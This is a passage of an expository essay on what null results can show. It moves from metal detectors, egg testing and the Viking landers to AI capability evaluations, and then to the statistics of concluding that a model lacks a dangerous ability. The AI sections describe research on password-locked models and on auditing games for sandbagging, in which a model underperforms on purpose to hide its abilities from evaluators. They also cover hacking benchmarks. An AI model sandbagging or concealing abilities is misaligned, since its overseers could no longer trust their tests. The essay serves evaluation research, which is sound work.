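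The same limit applies to any test. If a total mask had probability *q* of operating when the effect was present, the effect would produce a null result with probability at least *q*. The probability of a null result without the effect is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*q*. A 10 percent chance of a total mask limits the ratio to 10, and a 1 percent chance limits it to 100, however good the rest of the test is. Very strong claims of absence therefore require very strong evidence that nothing blocked the instrument.

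The 60 percent figure is open to Strevens's objection. One member of the team might put the chance that the filter was on at 30 percent and another at 90 percent. The first would then put the probability that the field is empty at about 72 percent, and the second at about 52 percent. Both think silence counts slightly towards an empty field, but only the first might act on it. They should report the whole range and say which guess about the filter produces each end. This disagreement is easier to resolve than one about extinct animals, because they can ask whoever used the detector whether the filter was on.

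### Masks that depend on the effect

So far the filter has been equally likely to be on in fields with and without a ball. Now suppose the detector has a safety cut-out that silences it over large pieces of iron, which a cannonball always triggers and a nail never does. The detector is silent in every field with a ball and in 95 percent of the others, so the ratio is 0.95, and silence slightly favours the presence of a ball. If nails made the detector sound in 30 percent of the empty fields, the ratio would fall to 0.7, and silence would leave only a 41 percent chance that the field was empty. Some blood tests can fail in this way when a hormone is so abundant that it overwhelms the antibodies meant to detect it.

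A milder dependence is probably more common. People who sweep old battlefields may switch the filter on because the soil is full of scrap iron, and old battlefields are also where cannonballs lie. Suppose the filter is on in 80 percent of fields with a ball and 40 percent of those without. Learning that it was on lowers the probability that the field is empty from one half to one third. The detector's silence still provides no evidence, but the setting does, because the operator chose it after looking at the ground.

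The rays made the gas in Hertz's experiment conduct, which ruined his deflection test. The conduction he noticed does not by itself show that the rays were charged, because X-rays are uncharged and also make gas conduct.

### Revising an upper limit

Many null results come from a series of trials and support an upper limit on how often something happens. Suppose a laboratory tests 60 eggs from a farm for salmonella and finds none infected. If a fraction *r* of the farm's eggs are infected and the test never misses, the probability of this result is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. This probability falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 4.9 percent, so the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 5 percent of the eggs are infected. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

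Later the laboratory discovers that its test catches only half of infected eggs. The result still limits the rate of infections that the test can catch to about 5 percent, but the true rate could be twice as high:

revised limit = original limit / sensitivity

If the test catches half of infected eggs, the new upper limit on the share of eggs infected is about 10 percent. If it catches only a tenth, the limit is about 50 percent. At a sensitivity below about 5 percent, the 60 clean results are compatible with every egg being infected. To restore a limit of 5 percent, the laboratory would need about 120 clean results at a sensitivity of one half, or 600 at one tenth.

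Laboratories usually estimate the sensitivity from a small experiment. If the laboratory infects 20 eggs and the test detects 10 of the infections, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 30 percent. At that sensitivity, the limit is about 16 percent. The laboratory can be at least 90 percent confident in this limit, because each of the two estimates behind it has a 5 percent chance of being wrong in the unfavourable direction.

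This correction assumes that every infected egg has the same independent chance of being caught. Suppose instead that the test always catches one strain of salmonella and never catches another. The 60 clean results then limit the first strain to 5 percent but set no limit on the second, even if the two strains are equally common elsewhere.

A fault that affects the whole batch can weaken the result even more. If there was a 50 percent chance that somebody forgot an essential ingredient on the day of the tests, the probability of 60 clean results was at least 50 percent however many eggs were infected. The laboratory therefore cannot exclude any infection rate with 95 percent confidence. An infected egg had a 50 percent chance of being caught here too, but dividing the 5 percent limit by one half would give a limit of 10 percent, which the data do not support.

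### Too few data and a blocked instrument

A null result can also be weak because the researchers collected too few data. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues reanalysed 15 null results from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments. The project counted a repeat as successful if neither it nor the original found a statistically significant effect, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues point out that a researcher can almost always meet this standard by running a repeat too small to detect an effect.

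Pawel and colleagues applied two better standards. One was the equivalence test, in which researchers choose a range of effects small enough to count as absent for practical purposes, then check whether the confidence interval lies entirely within it. They used a generous range of 0.74 standard deviations on either side of zero, and only four of the 15 results passed in both the original study and the repeat. Eleven had met the project's standard, but for all 11 to pass the equivalence test, the range would have to extend more than two standard deviations each way, which Pawel and colleagues call unrealistic.

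Their other standard was the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over the sizes an effect might have if it exists. Only one of the 15 results had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect both times.

The project's experiments varied widely. Goetz and colleagues' original study and its replication had fairly large samples and small estimated effects, and their Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1 favoured no effect. Dawson and colleagues' original study and its replication had very small samples and large but uncertain estimates. Their Bayes factors of 1.1 and 1.8 slightly favoured an effect, although the project had counted the pair as a successful replication of a null result.

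Readers can tell from a wide confidence interval that a study had too few data, but a mask may leave no sign in the numbers. Suppose 1,600 people take part in a drug trial, half of them on placebo, and the instrument that measures their symptoms produces only random noise. Suppose the two groups have the same average. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.08 standard deviations, so the result easily passes an equivalence test. Under the assumptions Pawel and colleagues used, the Bayes factor is about 40 in favour of no effect. The correct Bayes factor is 1, because the instrument would have produced the same noise if the drug had worked.

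The calculation gives 40 because it assumes that an effect on the patients would show up in the data. Adding patients makes the mistake worse. With 6,400 patients, the factor would be 80. If the researchers had allowed for even a 10 percent chance that the instrument was broken, the factor of 40 would have dropped to about 8.

So neither of the better standards can show whether the four results that passed came from working instruments. Repeating an experiment closely helps if the original had too few data, but it is also likely to repeat any flaw that hid the effect. A researcher with a doubtful null result should run a positive control before paying for a larger sample.

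### What the Viking landers had recorded

Data that no longer support absence can become evidence for something else if the mask left traces in them. This may have happened with NASA's Viking landers, which searched for organic matter at two sites on Mars after landing in 1976. Each carried an instrument that heated soil to drive off any organic molecules or break them into gases, which it then separated and identified. According to *Permeation of photochemically-generated gaseous chlorine dioxide on Mars*, a 2024 paper, the instruments could detect organic compounds at parts per billion, yet they found none native to Mars. This was surprising because about a million kilograms of carbon-rich meteorites, comets and dust fall on Mars every year.

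The null result also affected the search for life. In Labeled Release, one of Viking's biological experiments, soil mixed with organic nutrients gave off carbon dioxide, as it would if microbes were feeding on them. The reaction did not occur if the soil had first been heated enough to sterilize it. *What Is Life*, a 2004 paper, says that these results alone would have been a plausible indication of life. The main argument against that reading was that life without organic matter is hard to imagine.

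In 2008 another lander, Phoenix, found that perchlorate, a compound of chlorine and oxygen, made up about 0.6 percent of the soil in the Martian Arctic. Christopher McKay, a NASA scientist, told the Washington Post that perchlorate can lie beside organic molecules for billions of years without breaking them down, but rapidly destroys them when the soil is heated. Viking looked for organic molecules by heating the soil, so its method would have caused perchlorate to destroy any that were there.

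The landers' instruments were working. *Clays and the Origin of Life*, a 2022 review, notes that the instruments passed their controls and detected traces of chlorine compounds, which the Viking scientists attributed to cleaning solvents from Earth. One control, a run with an empty oven on the way to Mars, could show whether the instrument was clean, but not what Martian soil would do to organic molecules in the oven.

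In *Reanalysis of the Viking results suggests perchlorate and organics at midlatitudes* (2010), Navarro-González, Vargas and colleagues re-examined the chlorine compounds Viking had recorded. They added a little perchlorate to Chilean desert soil that contained organic matter and heated it as Viking had. The mixture gave off the same compounds, according to *Missing Piece Inspires New Look at Mars Puzzle*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The team then estimated how much organic carbon the Martian samples might have held. *Viking landers did detect organics on Mars* (2011) gives the estimates as 1.5 to 6.5 parts per million at the first site and 0.7 to 2.6 at the second, hundreds or thousands of times more than a few parts per billion.

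It is as if the friend at the cabin had swept away the bear tracks and left broom marks in the snow. The marks are good evidence of a bear if he sweeps only after a bear has visited, but much weaker evidence if he also clears the path every morning. How strongly Viking's chlorine compounds support the presence of Martian organic matter depends on how likely they were to appear without it.

Critics were not convinced that the organics came from Mars. Anderson (2010), a planetary scientist, called the news underwhelming in a first reaction titled *Jaded by Mars Organics*. Klaus Biemann, who had led Viking's organic analysis, and Jeffrey Bada published a *Comment on “Reanalysis of the Viking results suggests perchlorate and organics”* (2011), and Navarro-González and McKay answered it in a *Reply to comment by Biemann and Bada* (2011).

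The experiment with Chilean soil showed that perchlorate and organic matter could have produced the traces Viking found, but not that they did. Martian perchlorate could also have reacted with carbon that the landers had brought from Earth, and no one had measured perchlorate at either Viking site. However, one of the compounds, chloromethane, is a gas above about −24 °C, so it is unlikely to have been used as a cleaning fluid.

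Later missions have strengthened the case. The Curiosity rover found perchlorate far from the Martian Arctic, and other researchers found it in two meteorites from Mars, so it was probably in Viking's soil as well. Curiosity and Perseverance have both detected organic matter, which rebuts the claim that Mars has none but does not prove that the few samples Viking heated contained any. Better evidence about those samples comes from a reanalysis of Viking's data, which found traces of chlorobenzene, a compound Curiosity had also identified in Martian rock. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars*, a 2026 review, considers it likely that the chlorobenzene came from Martian organic matter reacting with chlorine compounds, and that perchlorate had kept Viking from identifying organic matter.

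Even without perchlorate, Viking might have missed the organic matter that Curiosity found. *Origin of Life on Mars*, a 2021 review, explains that Viking could heat soil only to 500 °C, whereas Curiosity's samples released the organic matter above that temperature. Viking also held its samples at full heat for only 30 seconds, used about a tenth as much material as Curiosity, and could collect only loose soil, which protects organic molecules less well than rock does. Its null result was always better evidence against organic matter that escapes easily from loose soil than against organic matter on Mars in general.

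None of this is direct evidence of life, because meteorites would have delivered organic matter to a lifeless planet too. It does weaken the main argument against a biological reading of the Labeled Release experiment, so the experiment now has to be judged mostly on its own results. *Clays and the Origin of Life* reports that scientists now presume chemical reactions can account for all of Viking's biological results. However, *Did Viking 1 find life on Mars 50 years ago?* (David, 2026) describes the question as unresolved.

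The Indian Express' *Viking 1 at 50* (2026) reports that the biochemist Steven Benner thinks Viking probably did find microbes, at about 1,000 cells per gram of soil. Ben Clark, a member of the original science team, replies that unusual minerals could have caused the reaction. He also says Viking may not have offered the right nutrients for microbes that live on hydrogen or sulfate. If he is right, the biological experiments could have missed such microbes for a reason unrelated to perchlorate.

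## Finding out whether an AI test hid what the model could do

Ben Clark worried that the Viking landers may have offered Martian microbes the wrong food. People who test AI models have a similar worry, because a model that fails a task in one set-up often succeeds in another. But they can usually test the same model again, and they can hide an ability in a model to see whether a test finds it.

### Where a mask can enter

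Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find mistakes in a shop's accounts. She prepares 100 ledgers, each with one wrong entry, and writes a prompt asking the model to find it. The harness, the software that runs the test, shows the model a ledger, lets it use any tools she has provided, and passes its answer to a grader, often another program, which compares it with an answer key. If the model finds only five of the 100 mistakes, she has a null result, meaning the test did not show that the model is competent at bookkeeping.

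A model that was good at accounts could still have scored five for several reasons:

- The prompt demanded a bare answer, which left the model no room to work through the sums.
- The model had no calculator or spreadsheet.
- The harness stopped it after a few steps, or allowed it only one attempt.
- The model refused, perhaps because the ledgers contained customers' bank details.
- The model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

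All of these are forms of under-elicitation, because the model had an ability that the test did not bring out. The test itself can also be faulty. If the answer key for one ledger lists the wrong entry, a correct answer will fail, and a grader written to match "£40.00" may reject "40". A better prompt or a larger computing budget will not fix these faults.

Some problems that hide a model's ability are easy to find. A transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did, will show a refusal or a run that ended halfway through a calculation. A bookkeeper who checks the failed answers by hand will notice an error in the answer key. A weak prompt is harder to detect, because the answers may look just like those of a model that is bad at accounting.

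In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. By their definition, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. If the task is to translate French words, an evaluator can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot paste a French dictionary into the prompt. They point out that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might bring it out.

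### Abilities that researchers hid themselves

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know how well elicitation works, but they knew of few natural cases in which a model had a hidden ability, so they created some. They fine-tuned a capable model (trained it further on chosen examples) to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the ability without using the password.

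This is a positive control for elicitation, like burying a cannonball in a field to test whether a sweep finds it. The researchers could use the password to see what the model could do, and so measure how much each method missed.

The researchers locked five abilities behind a password: writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code and, in very small models, applying a chain of simple functions to some numbers. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best for unlocking them. When the task called for a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. On code criticism, fine-tuning never brought the model up to the level it reached with the password.

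Demonstrations from one branch of maths also unlocked the others, even when each branch had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had not locked were much less effective. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many were used. The researchers thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because the company had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

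When the researchers had no demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours the correct attempts. This recovered most of the locked performance in code and code criticism. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at maths that training had few correct solutions to favour. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when nearly all of a model's ability is hidden.

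Felix Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a locked model with a second layer of training, which makes its internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. The researchers expected this to make the ability harder to recover.

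*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and the other had to identify those two. In the first phase, the searchers could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly. Prompting misled them because some prompts raised the scores of ordinary models more than the score of one of the models trained to underperform.

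In the second phase, the searchers could also train the models, and they fine-tuned them on a single correct demonstration for each test. This exposed one locked model, though the searchers still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, where the other locked model underperformed. The researchers tried it there afterwards, and it worked. Training the models not to refuse did not recover any hidden performance, and training on a different test did not help with a model that underperformed only selectively.

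The results also show that elicitation can teach a model new skills as well as reveal hidden ones. On the hacking puzzles, the second locked model's score rose by 13 percentage points with the password but by about 35 points after training on one demonstration. The scores of ordinary models sometimes rose by 10 points. At noughts and crosses, most models became nearly perfect after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had seen. A higher score after training is therefore good evidence that the model can now do the task, but it does not measure how much the original test hid.

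Natural failures may be harder to overcome than planted locks. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locks follow a simple rule, whereas an ability might go unused for much more complicated reasons. They had also trained most of their models to do the task well shortly before locking them, so the ability may have been unusually easy to reach. When they built small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

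Another limitation is that a password lock hides only what a prompt could bring out, so recovering it doesn't show what the model might do with a debugger or internet access. If an elicitation method fails to recover a planted ability, it has a known blind spot. But recovering one is a fairly easy control, and a method that passes may still miss natural failures, just as a detector that finds a ball under the turf may miss one a metre down.

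### Low scores that a second test overturned

Meta released *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests, to track how good AI was becoming at attacking software. Some of the tests gave models small programs with flaws to exploit. No model did very well, and *CyberSecEval 2* concluded that the models of the day were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. It gave the model an entire program and required an answer with no reasoning and no chance to try anything out. Glazunov and Brand let models reason at length, run scripts, inspect the program in a debugger and check their own answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the "buffer overflow" tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, the maximum.

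They had also allowed the model up to 20 attempts, which would raise almost any score, but they reported the combinations separately. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, but 0.71 in a single attempt with the new tools. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the tools and the room to reason. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 0.2 after 20 attempts with or without the tools.

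Their other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption", greatly overstates how much ability Meta's set-up hid. GPT-4 Turbo reached the 0.76, but its score in Meta's paper was 0.16. When Glazunov and Brand added software that detects crashes more reliably, its score on a single attempt with Meta's prompt doubled to 0.32, so the original test had apparently missed some of its successes. They also found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. With this removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with the tools and 20 attempts, against 0.32 with Meta's prompt and the same number of attempts, so Meta's set-up had still hidden some ability.

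A few months later, Palisade Research re-ran InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Google DeepMind had reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 puzzles, or 29 percent. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports 81 of 85 solved, or 95 percent. These figures come from different models and slightly different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them does not measure under-elicitation.

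The results for a single model, GPT-4o, make a better comparison. In the benchmark's usual set-up, it solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. With a planning step, more turns and a better-equipped computer, it solved 79 in five attempts. No single improvement explains the gain. Turtayev and colleagues found that their best design solved only four fewer puzzles with 10 turns instead of 30, and three fewer without the extra software.

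They also suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training. When they asked an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. Memorized answers could account for some of GPT-4o's successes, but the model had the same training in the weaker set-up, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 43 to 79.

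Project Zero's system became an agent called Big Sleep, which in October 2024 found an exploitable, previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program (Google Project Zero, 2024). Researchers have since moved to harder tests. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides an attack into 16 stages to measure partial success. Lee also runs models in their developers' own command-line programs to check whether the standard harness limits their performance.

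In May 2026 Lee concluded that publicly available models could routinely crash V8 but could not reliably complete the later stages of an attack. By September, the programmer Simon Willison had reported OpenAI's own scores of 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These scores do not show that Lee's test hid anything, because the newer models may simply be better. Only re-testing the older models can show what Lee's test missed.

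CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers, has had such a re-test. In late 2025 a Princeton team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the team's own harness, where the model scored 42 percent, according to the results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The team spent three days checking his results and declared the benchmark solved.

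The team's page for the tool, *Claude Code*, gives the new score as 78 percent. The grader had also rejected some correct work, and AIgazine, a news site, puts the score at 95 percent after people corrected the grading. If that figure is right, the harness had hidden about 36 points of the model's ability and the grader another 17. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42 percent with Claude Code, so the tool alone was not enough to produce a high score.

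### Whether a harness reveals an ability or supplies it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

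The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long conversation instead of dropping the early part. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

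| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by about 36 points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000.

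OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest the same thing.

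TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that OpenAI's software deserves the credit for Astra's score because it supplied something the model lacked. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

However, the adapter contains no information about the games. It preserves what the model has seen, done and thought, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' test it is more like telling the model to imitate a translator than giving it a dictionary. The people ARC Prize tested could also remember their earlier moves. Erasing a player's memory after every turn, even if she can keep notes, is a strange way to test whether she can learn a game.

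Another check is to run a weaker model in the same harness. If the harness could solve the games by itself, GPT-5.6 Sol should have scored about as high as Astra, but it reached only 38.3 percent with the same two features. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize ran Astra on a partly private set. Still, it suggests that Astra needed both the model and the memory to get its near-perfect score.

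Whether the Standard harness hid anything depends on what the score is used to show. The lower score, 62.7 percent, is poor evidence that Astra cannot master unfamiliar games, because the harness removed reasoning that OpenAI's own products preserve. The score does fairly show that Astra often fails when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AI with human-like general ability should succeed under those conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

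ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. Astra built maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools. That seems right for comparing Astra with people. But someone who wants to know what a criminal could do with a model has less reason to separate the model from its tools, because the criminal can use tools too.

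### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs. The model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and tests hidden from the model then check whether the change works. Companies used the scores for years to measure programming ability. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

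OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one. A further 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

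A failure on such a problem is very weak evidence that the model cannot program, because a correct repair would probably have failed too. Suppose a model can correctly repair half of the 138 bugs, and the faulty tests reject every repair. It will pass 28 of the 56 sound problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 20 percent. Of its 110 recorded failures, 41 will be correct repairs. If the evaluator drops the faulty problems, the score rises to 50 percent, as long as the model is about equally good at both groups.

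The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a good model kept failing them, and those are the most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 problems are about 16 percent of the full set of 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, not far above the best model's 80.9 percent. So the scores may have levelled off partly because few problems were left that a model could fairly solve.

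However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a detail that the problem didn't state, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned when a later version of the software had introduced that detail. The bugs and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked had been trained on at least some of them. Passing a faulty problem may therefore be better evidence of memory than of skill.

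The benchmark both understated and overstated ability, and the two errors do not reliably cancel. An evaluator who inspects only the failures will find the mistakes that lowered the score and miss those that raised it. For the same reason, anyone correcting CORE-Bench marks by hand should also have a sample of the passes checked.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks, including tests that were again too strict.

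### How the UK AI Security Institute checks its elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". The Institute's researchers try prompts that break a task into steps, and they give models tools such as a command line or internet access. They may also pick the best of several answers or have copies of a model criticise one another. The Institute cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

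Researchers follow a checklist in these experiments. They establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They keep test material out of the examples they use for elicitation. They look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

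The Institute also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. Some attackers know the subject well enough to write good prompts and recognise a good answer, and some can pay for many copies of a model to work together. A test with a simple prompt and no tools might fairly represent what a beginner could do but badly underestimate what an expert could do. Evaluators therefore need to describe the user a low score is meant to represent.

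Researchers also check a test by reading transcripts of what the models did, which is the most direct way to catch a broken tool or a run that stopped too soon. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) presents early results from analysing some of the thousands of transcripts that the institute's tests generate.

The Institute also belongs to NAAIMES, an international network of ten members that published shared guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends marking every model's answers in the same way, but allows evaluators to use different prompts for different models to see each one's best performance. It says they should record each change to the set-up, why they made it and how it affected the score. It also warns that elicitation can overfit. If the evaluator with the 100 ledgers keeps adjusting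 her prompt until the model gets them all right, the prompt may work only on those ledgers. She could check by setting aside another 20 ledgers and testing the final prompt on them.

Evaluators cannot learn from a checklist how much hidden ability they would still miss, but they could estimate it by running their whole procedure on a password-locked model and comparing the result with the model's score when they supply the password. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train a model on the test task itself to remove any deliberate underperformance. Outside evaluators often cannot train the model, and the auditing game produced no equally reliable method for them.

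## Deciding what a negative AI evaluation still supports

Companies use negative evaluations to decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. If a test turns out to have failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the company has to decide how much of its original conclusion still holds, often before anyone can run a better test.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone break into a small firm's computers. Its testers set up 300 practice networks, describe each one to the model and ask for a plan of attack in a single reply. A technician follows every plan exactly, and none gets him in. The company concludes that the model cannot help people do this.

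This is an inability argument, which infers that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Some inability arguments need no test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, are enough to conclude that it cannot process audio. But nobody can tell from a current model's design how well it hacks, so the company has to rely on the test, and its argument needs three premises.

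One assumption is that the tasks cover the danger, which here means that the practice networks resemble real ones. Evaluators often have to use a stand-in because they cannot safely or legally measure the real thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with AI. Evaluators cannot test that directly, but they can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose checking each stand-in against similar tasks that researchers can measure. They suggest the modest standard that a stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks.

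The company also has to assume that its testers got at least as much out of the model as the people it worries about would. Finally, the testers must have made enough attempts that they would probably have seen a success if the model succeeded often enough to matter.

Under-elicitation removes the premise that the testers drew out of the model what an attacker could. An attacker could connect the model to hacking tools and let it react to what it finds, which the testers never tried. Pointing this out undercuts the company's conclusion. If the testers then try it and the model breaks into 40 of the 300 networks, they have also rebutted the conclusion.

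Even after both discoveries, the 300 failures are good evidence that a beginner who asks the model for a plan and follows it will rarely get in, because the test closely matched what such a beginner would do. The company can keep this narrower claim as long as beginners keep using the model that way. If someone publishes a free program that connects the model to hacking tools, beginners can use it too, and the old test will no longer represent them.

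### How many failures are enough

The premise about the number of attempts is the easiest to make precise. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous statistical evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters. They propose a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a threshold, *p*₀, for the success rate that would be worrying, and compares two hypotheses about the model's true rate, *p*:

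- The ability is present at a worrying rate: *p* ≥ *p*₀.
- The ability is absent for practical purposes: *p* < *p*₀.

The evaluator assumes that the model has the ability, and rejects this assumption only if a model with the ability would be very unlikely to succeed so few times. Many studies instead assume that there is no effect, so a small, careless study tends to produce a reassuring result. Under the evaluator's approach, a small study cannot show that the model lacks the ability.

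The evaluator can err by clearing a dangerous model or by failing to clear a safe one. If she accepts a 5 percent chance of clearing a model whose success rate is exactly at the threshold, the arithmetic is the same as for the salmonella tests. She needs 29 independent trials without a success for a threshold of 10 percent, and 299 for a threshold of 1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299.

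An evaluator who runs only the minimum number of trials has a substantial chance of making the other error, failing to clear a safe model. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent is well below a 10 percent threshold, but it has about a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 29 trials. One success is enough to prevent clearance. If the evaluator instead runs 46 trials and allows one success, she still clears a model at the threshold less than 5 percent of the time, and her chance of clearing the safe model rises from 75 to 92 percent.

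She can also check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough either way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. If she is testing for several abilities, she needs a stricter standard for each. With ten abilities, all exactly at their thresholds, separate tests with a 5 percent error rate would have about a 40 percent chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by ten, which raises the 29 trials to 51.

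Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections of this kind because they can hide real risks. They have in mind studies that start from the assumption that the model is harmless, where a strict correction makes a danger harder to detect. Their advice is compatible with using a strict correction in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, because there it makes a model harder to clear.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them. Having too few trials is a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a test with 520 harmful requests, all of which the model handles safely. If a dangerous model would give a harmful answer 1 percent of the time and an acceptable model 0.5 percent of the time, the acceptable model is about 14 times as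 likely to give no harmful answers, so the result is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the acceptable model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, and the same result is almost no evidence.

### Trials that share a mask

These calculations all assume that the trials are independent, which they aren't if a mask affects every trial. Suppose the software in the network test cut off each plan after the first page. All 300 plans would fail for the same reason, so the testers would learn no more from 300 failures than from one.

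The 5 percent error rate then understates the chance of missing the ability. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a fault was hiding the ability, a model whose success rate is at the 1 percent threshold has at least a 14.5 percent chance of failing all 299 trials (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). More trials cannot bring this below 10 percent.

A weaker kind of dependence is probably more common. An evaluator might make her 300 attempts by testing the model ten times on each of 30 networks. If the model either always or never gets into a given network, she has learned no more than she would from one attempt per network, and her upper limit on the success rate is about 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

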